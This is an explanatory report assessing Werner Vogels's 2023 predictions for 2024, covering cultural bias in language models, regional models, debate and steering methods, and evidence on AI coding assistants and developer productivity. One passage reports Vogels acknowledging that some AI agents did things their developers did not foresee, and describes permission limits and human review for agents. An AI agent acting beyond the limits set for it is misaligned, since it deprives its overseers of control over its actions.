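# Werner Vogels's tech predictions for 2024: culturally aware AI, AI-assisted developers, FemTech and education

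## What did Vogels predict, and what view of AI risk and bias does the post imply?

Werner Vogels is a Dutch computer scientist who has been chief technology officer (CTO) of Amazon since 2005. He worked in health care, in academic research and at a start-up before joining the company in 2004, according to Brady's *Amazon CTO’s 2026 tech predictions include the dawn of the ‘renaissance developer’* (2025). He spends much of his job talking to customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, which rents out computing power and storage and sells AI and developer tools. Vogels gave a keynote at re:Invent, AWS's yearly conference in Las Vegas, for 14 years, until December 2025, when he announced that he would stay at Amazon but stop giving the keynote, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon CTO Werner Vogels foresees rise of the ‘renaissance developer’* (2025).

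Vogels publishes technology predictions each year to accompany re:Invent. Tech Wire Asia (2022) noted that the 2022 post went up while he was on stage. He published the next edition, *Tech predictions for 2024 and beyond*, on his blog, All Things Distributed, on 30 November 2023. It is about 2,700 words long. Sharma (2023) reported the predictions from re:Invent for *The National* the same day. Amazon reissued the post on 7 February 2024 in a news release that Publicnow (2024) distributed. People often date the post to December, perhaps because the trade press was still covering it then.

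### Language models and training data

The first forecast depends on how a large language model (LLM) learns. An LLM is a program trained on very large amounts of text, called its training data. During training, the program predicts the next word or part of a word in a passage, and a procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the correct prediction slightly more likely. After an enormous number of repetitions, the program can answer questions and write prose or code.

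The model learns what words mean from the words that appear near them, rather than by looking them up in a dictionary. In a 2024 interview, Newsbytes.PH's *Amazon CTO*, Vogels gives the example of "table", which means furniture when a glass and a spoon are mentioned nearby, but probably a database when rows and columns are. Gaps in the training data therefore affect what the model writes. If most weddings in the data feature a white dress, a model asked to describe a bride will tend to put her in white, even for a user in India, where she might well wear a colourful lehenga.

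Many LLMs were trained partly on Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. Vogels says roughly 46% of it is in English, and adds that the content is more Western than that figure suggests because much of the material in other languages is Western too. He also told Newsbytes.PH that existing systems translate a user's language into English, process it in English and translate the result back. LLMs generally take in Tagalog or Arabic text directly, without that translation step, but his complaint about the balance of the data doesn't depend on this claim.

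### The four forecasts

Vogels's first prediction is that generative AI will become culturally aware, meaning it will recognise a user's cultural setting and answer in a way that fits it. He says that perfect translation would not be enough. He expects progress to come from regional models, which developers build or adapt for one country, language or culture, such as Jais for Arabic, and from methods that let models learn from each other's answers.

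Vogels's second prediction is that FemTech, the industry's term for technology products and services for women's health, "finally takes off." He cites a 197% rise in funding over the previous year. He expects investment to grow, care to combine clinics with online services, and data from wearables and home tests to reduce misdiagnosis.

The third prediction concerns AI coding assistants, which write, explain, test or change software at a developer's request. Vogels expects them to go from generating code snippets to being collaborators that can explain a large system to a newcomer or move a whole application off an outdated version of Java. He also expects engineering teams to become more productive, build better systems and release them sooner.

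In his last prediction, on education, Vogels argues that universities alone cannot keep up with technology, so companies will train people at scale, much as electricians and welders learn on the job. He doesn't expect degrees to disappear, and he describes this as a matter of choice.

### No deadline and no measure

Vogels sets no deadline for these predictions. He writes "in the coming years" about both cultural awareness and coding assistants, and "we will see" about FemTech and education. He also sets no thresholds, such as a level of investment, a share of developers, or a test of cultural awareness that a model must pass.

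Some press reports added a date that Vogels had not given. TradeArabia's headline, *Generative AI to ‘become culturally aware’ in 2024*, included the year, but the article kept the phrase "the coming years". Parks (2023) likewise wrote in *Amazon Tech Guru* that for Vogels, 2024 would be all about cultural awareness. Amazon came close to doing the same when its February release introduced the forecasts as four areas to watch "this year", but saying that something deserves attention this year is a weaker claim than saying it will be finished.

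It would be unfair to mark Vogels down for missing a deadline that journalists invented. But an open-ended forecast has the opposite problem, which is that it can come true and can never fail. Several of these trends were also well under way when he wrote, so their mere continuation shouldn't earn much credit. To judge the forecasts in December 2026, three years on, one has to put them as questions with a possible "no":

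- Do leading LLMs now handle culturally specific requests clearly better than the models of 2023 did, and do large numbers of people use regional models?
- Has investment in FemTech kept growing since 2023, and is there evidence of better diagnosis or treatment, as opposed to more apps?
- Do most developers use AI coding assistants for more than generating code, and do their teams deliver more, or sooner, without a loss of quality?
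- Have employers' own training programmes grown into a route into technical jobs that people take in place of a degree?

Three years is a reasonable wait for the questions about software, but it is short for health outcomes, where an answer of "not yet" would be weak evidence against a prediction.

Vogels's list for 2027 is similarly vague about time. Vellante (2026) discussed it with him in *Predictions 2027 and beyond* and found that it mixed immediate priorities with much longer research horizons. Vellante thought readers had to separate the two to understand the forecasts.

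### Why he predicts, and what AWS sells

In a podcast interview, Changelog's *Werner Vogels predicts the future* (2025), Vogels said he started making predictions because forecasts by large technology companies and consultancies had always struck him as "a bit self-serving" and did not match what he saw on his travels. He also wants to raise subjects that people find hard to discuss, such as menopause. He said a later prediction, about quantum computers breaking today's encryption, was meant to make people act now. Some of his predictions are therefore closer to advocacy than to forecasting, and are likely to lean towards what he would like to see.

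Vogels told a conference in Amsterdam that he is "pretty good" at making predictions because millions of businesses run on Amazon's cloud and he can see what they are building. (CEOInterviews.AI lists the talk as *HEADLINER* (2026), but he remarks in it that everybody thinks AI began six months ago, which suggests he gave it in 2023.) This is a real advantage, but his sample is skewed towards AWS customers, such as start-ups that build on it, and leaves out organizations such as hospitals with no interest in the cloud.

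Vogels does not seem to have systematically scored his past predictions. The closest he comes in the 2023 post is a remark about his 2021 forecast that generative AI would help developers write more secure and reliable code. "We are seeing exactly that," he writes, citing a survey by the programmers' site Stack Overflow in which 70% of respondents used or planned to use AI tools. That figure is evidence of adoption, but not of more secure code. One of the Changelog hosts told him that his predictions "mostly come somewhat true in a couple of years". Both this friendly assessment and the predictions themselves are hard to check.

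AWS has a commercial interest in all four predictions. Culturally aware AI requires more models to be trained and hosted, and AWS hosts regional models such as Falcon, from the United Arab Emirates, according to *Amazon’s Werner Vogels on how cloud, data, and culture are shaping AI* (Geronimo, 2025). AWS also sells tools to developers. The FemTech forecast relies on "cloud technologies" and names an AWS customer, the health platform Maven, as a leader in the field, and the education forecast advertises the AWS Cloud Institute. AWS presented the predictions to start-ups as a guide to opportunities, and Mi3, an Australian trade publication, ran them next to Amazon's pledge to give two million people free AI training by 2025. AWS's revenue has since grown, reaching an annual rate of $169 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 37% higher than a year earlier, according to TMTPost's *Werner Vogels谈亚马逊的AI理念*,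 a Chinese article on his ideas about AI.

Brady says that Vogels has "a vested interest". The post's success stories, several of which come from Amazon or its customers, are therefore weak evidence for the trends they illustrate. The forecasts may still be right, since a company can profit from a real trend.

### Bias as missing data

Readers have to infer Vogels's views on AI risk and bias from his examples, which are fairly consistent. He never calls an AI model biased in the post. The word "biases" appears once, in a list of things that culture shapes in people, and the word "risk" does not appear.

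In each case the problem starts with missing data. LLMs are trained mostly on Western text, so one could suggest an alcoholic drink in response to an Arabic prompt that mentioned prayer. Medicine has been "male by default", so doctors diagnose women later for many diseases and misdiagnose them more often after a heart attack. The harm in both cases is that people miss out on a technology's benefits or get a worse version of it. Vogels made this point most directly when he told Newsbytes.PH that the Western world must not be the only one to benefit. He has long been concerned with this theme. According to Amazon, he described access to data at the United Nations' AI for Good summit as a privilege that not everyone has. Digital Watch's *Using AI to tackle our planet’s most urgent problems* covers a talk in which he offered open data as the way to close the "data divide".

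If the problem is a gap in the data, the remedy is more varied data and more technology to use them. For medicine, Vogels also cites stigma and a shortage of investment as causes.

There is good reason to accept this diagnosis. Vogels reports that a model trained on Arabic text suggested tea or coffee when given the same prompt, as one would expect if the data were at fault. But not all the remedies he names address that problem. One is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model's judgements help to train another. If the judging model was trained on different text, it may pass on something new. Another is multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model propose answers, criticise each other's reasoning and settle on one. Because the copies share the same training data, their debate can catch a slip in reasoning but can't supply a custom missing from that data.

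Data can also cause harm through what they contain. In the Amsterdam talk, Vogels warned that bias and hate speech will turn up in a model if developers train it on massive data sets without knowing what is in them. Adding more text doesn't fix that problem and could make it worse. Someone has to inspect the data and remove harmful material, but the 2023 post doesn't mention this work.

### What the post leaves out

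The post's only explicit check on AI is that "developers will still need to plan and evaluate outputs." Vogels does not discuss misuse of AI, privacy, or the possibility of people losing control of an AI system. He does not mention hallucination, in which LLMs fluently state falsehoods, and he brings up accuracy only to predict that it will improve. He does not discuss job loss either. He recalls that with earlier inventions "jobs changed" and "people adapted", and he expects developers to have more work than ever.

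He has talked about most of these subjects elsewhere, including in the Amsterdam talk, where he raised privacy and safety and insisted that AI systems make predictions and people make the decisions. He has become steadily firmer about false answers. In 2024 he told Newsbytes.PH that Common Crawl contains plenty of material that may be untrue, so "you still need to use your brain". A year later he told Geronimo that businesses cannot tolerate hallucinations, and recommended automated reasoning, a branch of AI that uses logic to test an answer against stated rules. By July 2026 he was describing LLMs as optimised for plausibility rather than truth and unable to verify their own output, according to *Werner Vogels*, a CEOInterviews.AI profile compiled from his transcripts with the help of AI.

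This last remark does not fit easily with the 2023 post. Better data will help if a model produces false statements because of gaps in its training data. But if it produces them because its training rewarded whatever sounded likely, it would still do so in every language, even with perfectly balanced data. In the July talk, Vogels proposed building checks into the systems around the model and using open data to make checking easier.

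Misuse entered the predictions a year later, when All Things Distributed's *Tech predictions for 2025 and beyond* (2024) discussed disinformation and presented AI tools as a way to fight it. In 2025 Vogels told Brady he worried that companies would use companion robots to advertise to the lonely people who trust them. Amazon's (2026) summary of his latest list calls him a self-described techno-optimist who accepts that people can use technology for malicious ends.

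Vogels's statements about jobs are less consistent. Talking to Brady about human contact, he recalled Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, saying that AI might take 10% to 20% of some jobs and half of others. Vogels agreed that AI would take over "as a job taker and as an efficiency tool", though not as a social one. But Nolan (2026), in *Amazon’s CTO on how developers can ride the AI-powered coding wave*, reports that he considers the anxiety about junior engineers mostly noise, and in September 2026 he said that there was "absolutely no evidence that jobs are disappearing". Perhaps he means that AI will take over tasks without eliminating jobs, which would reconcile these statements, but he hasn't said so explicitly.

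Vogels comes closest to discussing control of AI in the TMTPost article, written around a visit to Shenzhen and published in October 2026. By then he was talking about AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. He acknowledged that some agents had recently done things their developers did not foresee, but said that AI has no will of its own and that whoever builds an agent is responsible for what it does. Amazon has developed a language, Dogwood, in which customers specify what an agent may do, and software that blocks everything else. Where lives are at stake, he thinks a person may need to review everything before the agent acts. Holding builders responsible settles who is to blame when an agent misbehaves, but preventing the misbehaviour is left to the limits and the reviewers. How well the limits work depends on how well the people who write them foresee what an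 agent might do.

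## Has generative AI become culturally aware?

In his first forecast, Vogels expected models to adapt to their users' cultures, regional models to lead this change, and models to learn about culture from one another. These predictions could come true separately. For instance, the first could hold without the other two if large American companies made their own models better at adapting.

### The evidence Vogels started from

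The story about alcohol after prayer comes from *Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous, Ryan and Xu, 2023), a paper by a team at Georgia Tech. The team gave language models the start of an Arabic sentence, "After Maghrib prayer I'm going with friends to drink", and let them finish it. BLOOM, a large multilingual model, completed it with alcohol, while AraGPT-2, a model trained on Arabic text, completed it with coffee or tea. Vogels's account in All Things Distributed matches the May 2023 version of the paper.

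The researchers also devised the Cultural Bias Score. They collected Arabic tweets, blanked out a word such as the name of a drink, and measured the probability a model gave to various Arab and Western words for filling the gap. The score is the share of Arab–Western word pairs in which the model gives the Western word the higher probability.

Suppose the sentence is "I drank ___ with my friends", the Western drinks are Scotch and Irish cream, and the Arab ones are karak (a spiced tea), jallab and tamarind. Pairing each Western drink with each Arab one gives six pairs. If the model gives karak a probability of 5%, Scotch 4%, jallab 3%, tamarind 2% and Irish cream 1%, the Western drink is more likely in two of the six pairs (Scotch with jallab and Scotch with tamarind), so the score is 33%. The real test used 34 drinks from each culture, which makes 1,156 pairs per sentence, and averaged the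 scores over 52 sentences. It did the same for seven other topics, including food, names and sports clubs.

Averaged over all topics, the six Arabic-only models scored between 45% and 55%, and the five multilingual models scored between 53% and 61%. Arabic-only training did help, but four of the six Arabic-only models scored above 50%, meaning they still leaned slightly Western. Naous and colleagues suggest this is because much Arabic text is about Western subjects. Vogels's post omits this finding, which matters for his forecast because it means that a model trained only on Arabic may not favour Arab culture.

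The researchers consider 0% the ideal score, which seems too strict. Many people in Cairo support a European football club, and a model that ranked every Arab club above every Western one would be wrong about them. A score of 50% on a sentence that fits either culture is therefore not as bad as it looks.

The score also covers only models that fill a gap using the words on both sides of it. BLOOM and AraGPT-2 use only the preceding words, so two native Arabic speakers judged their output instead. They classed 83% of the drinks BLOOM named as Western and 77% of those AraGPT-2 named as Arab. AraGPT-2 did well on most other topics too, although half of the clothing it named was Western. The version of ChatGPT available in March 2023 named Western drinks 51% of the time and Arab ones 20%. The AraGPT-2 results give Vogels's view some support, though they come from only four prompts per topic.

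For the 2024 version of *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous, Ryan and colleagues tested Jais, the Arabic and English model that Vogels had named as a sign of progress. Its conversational version, Jais-Chat, made similar errors to OpenAI's GPT-4, completing Arabic sentences with Western names, dishes or drinks. Both models also wrote stereotyped stories in which characters with Arab names tended to be born into poor, modest families, while those with Western names were more often wealthy or likeable.

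Missing data may not be the whole explanation, either. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, compared the same names and objects in Arabic and English and found a smaller gap between Arab and Western ones in English. A lack of training data about Arab culture would not easily explain that difference. In Arabic, the models had trouble with some words that were very common in the training data, because those words had several meanings. (Nour, for example, is a woman's name and also means "light".) Tokenization, the step that cuts text into pieces before a model processes it, is partly responsible because it keeps frequent words whole whatever they mean. The problem got worse with larger Arabic vocabularies, so collecting more Arabic text would not by itself fix it.

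### Have regional models led the way?

India is a good place to test the second claim because developers there have produced many models for Indian languages. In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues (2026) compared six of these Indic models with six global ones, including GPT-4o and versions of Meta's Llama. They used two tests of values and two of everyday practices, then watched people write with the models' help.

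The first test of values placed each model on a map of the world's cultures based on ten questions from the World Values Survey. When the researchers asked the questions plainly in English, the average American was closer to the average Indian than any Indic model was. The second test used 94 opinion-poll questions on which Indians and Americans disagree. Three Indic models leaned significantly towards the American answers, and the other three were roughly neutral.

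The tests of practices allow a more direct comparison, because developers built several of the Indic models by giving a global model further training on Indian-language text. If that training taught Indian culture, the new model should know more about it than the old one. On 46 multiple-choice questions about India, it mostly knew less:

| Global model | Indic model built on it | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
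|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | Gajendra | 57% | 45% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | Airavata | 57% | 52% |
| Gemma (7B) | Aryabhatta | 50% | 53% |
| Mistral 3.1 (24B) | Sarvam-M | 81% | 79% |

Results were even worse on questions of etiquette, such as whether a guest in India may pass the salt with her left hand. When told only the country, Sarvam-M got 35% of the Indian scenarios right, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. The Mistral model it was built on got 61%.

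In the writing study, 115 Indian participants wrote short essays on subjects such as a favourite food or festival. Some had no AI help, some got suggestions from GPT-4o, and the rest got them from Sarvam-M. In one Sarvam-M group, the model was told that the user was Indian. Without that instruction, 92% of Sarvam-M's first suggestions for foods and public figures were not Indian. For festivals, it suggested Diwali while GPT-4o suggested Christmas, but when one participant chose India's Independence Day, Sarvam-M suggested celebrating with a barbecue. With the instruction, all its first suggestions were Indian, but the descriptions read like a travel brochure, with "spices that tell a story". Essays written with Sarvam-M were only slightly closer to unaided Indian writing than those written with GPT-4o.

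This is strong evidence against regional models that rely on instructions translated from English, or on a small amount of local text alongside an enormous amount of Western text. Agarwal and colleagues point out that almost all the Indic models were built this way. The evidence is weaker against a model trained from the start on plenty of native writing, which is closer to what Vogels had in mind. AraGPT-2 suggests such a model can work, but Krutrim-2 suggests it may not, since it still leaned American even though an Indian company appears to have trained it from scratch.

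In 2026, Agarwal and colleagues cited Jais, one of the three models Vogels named, as a leading example of a regional model, but they did not test it. The debate experiment described below included Yi-1.5, a successor to Yi-34B, another model he named. Yi-1.5 was the most accurate of seven small models before the debates began. That is a respectable result for a Chinese–English model, but the test was written in English and covered 75 countries. None of these studies includes the third model, Japanese-large-lm. They also don't count users, so they can't show whether regional models opened generative AI to the "hundreds of millions of people" Vogels promised.

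Drew Breunig made a bolder forecast in a December 2023 blog post responding to Vogels, *LLMs generate average content. But the average is different in every culture*. He argued that an LLM gives the usual answer to a question, which differs from place to place, so governments and other groups with a stake in a culture would pay for their own models. He put the cost of a local equivalent of GPT-3.5 at about $10 million, a trivial sum for a state, and quoted Vladimir Putin's complaint that Western systems reflect Western norms. He expected app developers to support many models, partly because regulators would insist, and he expected OpenAI and Meta to be less dominant than earlier technology giants.

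Breunig was right about the direction. Agarwal and colleagues report that many countries are now building regional or "sovereign" models, and that companies such as Sarvam in India and Sakana in Japan are working on much larger ones. Breunig also saw that a state may want its own model to control its output, a motive Vogels doesn't discuss. But a state's own model can still handle the local culture poorly, as the Indian results show, and the views a government wants in the output may differ from those of its citizens.

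### Can models learn culture from one another?

Vogels wants models to cooperate partly because the world has too many cultures to build an LLM for each. He told Newsbytes.PH that there are about 7,500 languages and perhaps ten times as many cultures, or between 70,000 and 100,000. For example, a Filipino model might work with Japanese, Indonesian and American ones to reach the right answer for the context.

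The multiplier of ten is a guess, but the conclusion would hold with a much smaller one. But cooperation, like debate between copies, can't supply knowledge of a custom that none of the models has learned.

One of the two methods he named is reinforcement learning from AI feedback. A model writes two or more answers to the same question, and a second model, the judge, picks the best one, usually using written criteria. Developers use many such choices to train a scoring program that predicts the judge's preferences, then adjust the first model to write high-scoring answers more often. This is an inexpensive way to teach a model Iraqi manners if the judge's choices reflect them accurately. Otherwise, the training reinforces the judge's errors.

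Recent AI models are decent but unreliable judges of answers about culture. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026) had native speakers write 103 questions about Egyptian and Iraqi language and culture and grade three leading models' answers. Five leading models then graded the same answers, except those from their own company's models. The best judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, differed from the human grades by about 10 percentage points on average. The other four were too lenient, by 2 to 7 points, and all five were less accurate on culture than on language.

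Leniency alone would do little damage in training, because only the judge's ranking of the answers matters. It is more worrying that the judges failed most on criteria that depend on a native speaker's unstated sense of what fits, since a model trained on their feedback could keep making those mistakes without penalty. However, the study measured grading and did not train a model, and only one person graded each answer. It also comes from Perle AI, a company that has its own network of human experts and therefore some interest in showing that they are hard to replace.

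Vogels's other method, multi-agent debate, has had a direct test. Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, used about 2,600 short stories set in 75 countries, each with the question of whether a character's behaviour was socially acceptable. The researchers paired different models instead of copies of one. A debate went as follows:

1. Each of the two models gives its own verdict: yes, no or neither.
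2. Each comments on the other's verdict.
3. Each reads both sets of comments and gives a final verdict.
4. If they still disagree, a larger model, Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, reads the exchange and decides.

The seven small models averaged 67% accuracy on their own. Debate raised the average to 76% across the 21 possible pairings. But the larger model that settled the disagreements scored 79% alone, so in most cases a user would have done better to ask it directly. Debate is useful here mainly to someone who can run only small models.

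The experiment is also weak evidence on whether models can learn a custom from each other, because the researchers put the relevant custom in the prompt. Without it, the small models averaged only 49%. Adding it to the prompt raised the average by 18 points, about twice the gain from the debate that followed. The models also don't retain anything from a debate in later conversations unless developers train them on the transcripts.

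Ki and colleagues checked whether a judge with a Western leaning passed it on to the debates. They divided accuracy for each group of countries by accuracy for English-speaking ones, so that 1 means equal accuracy. The judge alone averaged 0.964, and debate averaged 0.972. The figure rose from 0.945 to 0.998 for West and South Asia but fell from 0.984 to 0.970 for Latin America. There is therefore no sign that the judge made the debates more Western. This is only mildly reassuring, because the judge stepped in only after a disagreement and was shown the correct custom. A judge that has to rely on its own knowledge, as in the Arabic study, is a harder case.

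There is some evidence that training on conversations between models can help. *AlignCultura* (Kashyap, Dras and Naseem, 2026) reported 18% fewer cultural failures from models with specialised cultural training. One of the approaches tested, CulturePark, gets its training data from conversations between models playing people of different nationalities, which is close to what Vogels described. But the test was entirely in English, another AI model wrote the reference answers, and automated judges did the scoring, so the results may partly measure agreement with other models.

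### Do models adapt to the person they are talking to?

A single large model could get round Vogels's arithmetic if it had been trained on some text about most cultures and only needed to be told which one applied. This is true to a fair extent. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of pumpkins, which are mostly green in Japan. GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but green when asked about pumpkins in Japan.

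They measured this gap with questions about names, cities and customs in Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. Models usually scored more than 10 percentage points higher when asked in English with a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" added than when asked in Turkish without it. The gap reached 68 points for one small model in Bengali. Adding a single local word to the prompt, such as a dish or a currency, removed most of the gap. So these models often had the knowledge but failed to use it, which is a more encouraging problem than the missing data Vogels blamed.

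Agarwal and colleagues found much less benefit from naming the country, probably because the questions were different. A model told that the user lives in Turkey can easily pick the Turkish name from a pair, but working out what Indians think about military rule is harder. Naming the culture had similar side effects in both studies. It made stories more alike and more stereotyped in the tests by Veselovsky and colleagues, and it filled the Indian essays with clichés.

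Veselovsky and colleagues reduced this drawback with a method called steering. They recorded a model's internal numbers while it processed questions with and without a cultural context, then subtracted the average for the questions without context from the average for those with it. Adding this difference while the model wrote shifted its answers towards the local culture, with more variety and fewer stereotypes than naming the country did. The same adjustment worked across languages and tasks. Steering requires access to a model's inner workings, so it is a tool for developers rather than ordinary users.

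Most people don't tell a chatbot their nationality, but they often reveal it indirectly. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) introduces CAPRI, a test built around such hints, with 4,992 conversations each tied to one of ten countries. For example, a user might mention buying a thermometer from Fnac, a French retailer, and then ask what temperature the one in a picture shows. A good answer would be in Celsius for this user but in Fahrenheit for an American.

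When the researchers asked directly where the user came from, the models were right about 80% of the time after one hint and almost always after two. But they often failed to use this when they answered the question about the thermometer, identifying a user as American and still giving the temperature in Celsius. Telling them to work out the user's background before answering helped a lot more than a general instruction to reason, and it nearly closed the gap in the best models.

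Units of measurement are about the easiest part of a culture to get right, since each country has an official answer, so models that fail at them will probably struggle with anything subtler. But Miao and colleagues tested only small and mid-sized models, the most capable being Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which is designed for speed. Within each family, larger models did better once they had the step-by-step instructions, and Veselovsky and colleagues also found smaller gaps in larger models. The best models of late 2026 therefore probably adapt better than the ones Miao and colleagues tested.

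Results on those models are scarce. The leading models in the study by Abdoli and colleagues made so many errors on Egyptian and Iraqi questions that their penalties typically outweighed their credits. But the question writers had revised or discarded any question a model answered perfectly in a trial run, so the scores show that hard cultural questions still exist, but not how often an ordinary user in Baghdad gets a bad answer. None of these studies tested a leading model from 2023 and one from 2026 on the same questions, so they can't show how much has changed.

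It is also hard to say what a model should adapt to. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Naming the culture brought models' answers closer to people's, but the models made each population look more uniform than it was and disproportionately reflected certain subgroups. People's answers to general values questionnaires also poorly predicted what they prioritized in a concrete situation, such as a family dispute. That weakens the World Values Survey map as evidence of how Indic models would treat Indian users, but it does not affect the writing study, in which actual Indian users received the barbecue suggestion.

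## Have AI assistants redefined developer productivity?

Vogels had been making versions of this forecast since 2021. In All Things Distributed's *How AI coding companions will change the way developers work*, from April 2023, he discussed Amazon's AI coding assistant, CodeWhisperer, with Doug Seven, who ran the product, and Sandeep Pokkunuri, who worked on it. CodeWhisperer completed code as a developer typed, or wrote it from a comment describing what it should do. Seven called it a calculator for developers, who would still have to understand its suggestions. Pokkunuri expected AI to translate code from one programming language to another "very soon". Vogels thought of it as a better tool rather than a new way of programming.

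Vogels went further in the forecast he published that November. He also made several claims that could come true separately, including that assistants would understand whole systems and that developers would have more work than ever.

### From novelty to necessity

The 70% that Vogels cited from Stack Overflow's 2023 survey included people who only planned to use AI tools. The share already using them was 44%, and it rose to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73% of those who use AI coding assistants or agents use them every day, and that a third of daily users spend at least four hours a day with AI.

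The 2026 figures aren't directly comparable with earlier ones because Stack Overflow changed the question. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) also warns that respondents choose to take part and mostly hear about the survey from Stack Overflow. It is hard to say which way this skews the results, since developers who get answers from AI have less reason to visit the site.

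METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, provides better evidence that AI has become a necessity. In late 2025 it offered developers $50 an hour to work on tasks they chose, on condition that they did about half of them without AI, and a growing share refused (METR, 2026).

Developers rely on these tools without trusting them much. In 2025, 33% trusted the accuracy of AI output, down from 43% a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*. The share who distrusted it rose from 31% to 46%, according to The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025). Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reported that 87% had some trust in AI, but it gave respondents different answers to choose from. The 87% includes the 48% who trust AI output when they can easily verify it and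 the 16% who trust it only for low-risk work. Many people who said in 2025 that they distrusted AI's accuracy could have chosen one of those answers without changing their minds. Only 7% trust AI for many tasks, including important decisions.

### Whole systems and old applications

Vogels wrote that assistants would instantly work out how a code change affects the rest of a system. Most developers use AI for narrower jobs. Stack Overflow found that 67% use it to generate code in areas they already know and 61% to find bugs, but only 20% to deploy, run or repair software that customers are using.

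FrontierCode 2.0, a test by the coding company Cognition, comes fairly close to measuring what Vogels had in mind. It grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer, who decides what goes into the code, would accept them. A maintainer may well reject a change that works but causes problems elsewhere. The best model in Anthropic's comparison, its own Claude Fable 5.2, scored 49.1%, so even its changes often fall short of what a maintainer would accept (Anthropic, "Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2", November 2026).

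Some of what a developer needs to know about a system isn't in the code. Computer Weekly's *Amazon CTO on the dawn of the renaissance developer* quotes Vogels making this point in 2025. He wrote that an AI model "doesn't sit in budget meetings", so it lacks the information that the customer service system must almost never fail, while an internal dashboard can go down for a while. A company could write these priorities down for the model, but Vogels was talking about ones that people leave unspoken.

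Vogels's example of migrating from Java 8 to Java 17 suits AI much better. Developers have to replace functions that the newer version dropped, update the application's outside libraries, then rebuild and test the application until it works again. The work is tedious, and the tests show fairly quickly whether a change has broken something.

Amazon used Amazon Q, the assistant that absorbed CodeWhisperer, to upgrade software on a large scale. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, wrote on LinkedIn in August 2024 that an upgrade which typically took 50 developer-days now took a few hours. He put the total saving at 4,500 developer-years and said that developers had shipped 79% of the AI-written changes without editing them.

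The 4,500 years are an estimate of how long the work would have taken by hand. At 50 days each, that is roughly 20,000 upgrades, so Jassy seems to assume that Amazon's engineers would otherwise have done them all themselves. They might well have left many old applications alone. Epoch AI, a research group that has estimated how long AI-written code would have taken engineers to write, treats such figures as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI people would build less or build differently. No outside body appears to have checked Amazon's numbers. Still, the claim that assistants could migrate whole applications has held up well, even if the saving was a good deal smaller than Jassy said.

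### Are developers faster?

People who use AI generally say that it makes them faster, but they can be badly wrong. In the METR study *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

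The average task time was 19% longer with AI than without it. The developers had predicted a 24% reduction, and after the study they still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%, and the experiment covered only developers who already knew their code extremely well.

Those tools are now long out of date. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones took 4% less, but both confidence intervals include zero. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), Becker, Rush and colleagues explain why they consider the results unreliable. The developers keenest on AI tended not to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants left out tasks they didn't want to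 do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, so they had trouble telling how long each task took.

These problems mostly make AI's benefits look smaller, so METR believes the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured. It has since tried giving everyone the same task. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up an AI training script, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot measures how quickly the tools are improving rather than how much they help in total. If one model can make people 1.8 times as fast as its predecessor did, the slowdown measured in early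 2025 is a poor guide to AI's effect on productivity in late 2026.

Survey results for the same period conflict. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents said AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. But the share of developers who told the software company Atlassian that AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). The surveys asked different questions, and people may now be comparing this year's tools with last year's instead of with no AI. METR's staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group in its survey.

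### Why more code is not more productivity

Companies can count code much more easily than time saved. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, and each engineer's daily contribution in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level (Infobae, October 2026, in "Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September"). As Becker and colleagues point out, AI can write longer code that does the same thing, and developers can split one piece of work into several smaller ones. The increase therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic's engineers became 45 times as productive.

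Code doesn't help customers until someone has reviewed and released it. Suppose a team writes ten changes a day and its reviewers can review ten. If AI raises the number written to 13 and nothing else improves, the team still releases ten a day, and after 20 working days 60 changes are waiting for review. If the AI-written changes also take longer to review, the team releases fewer than before.

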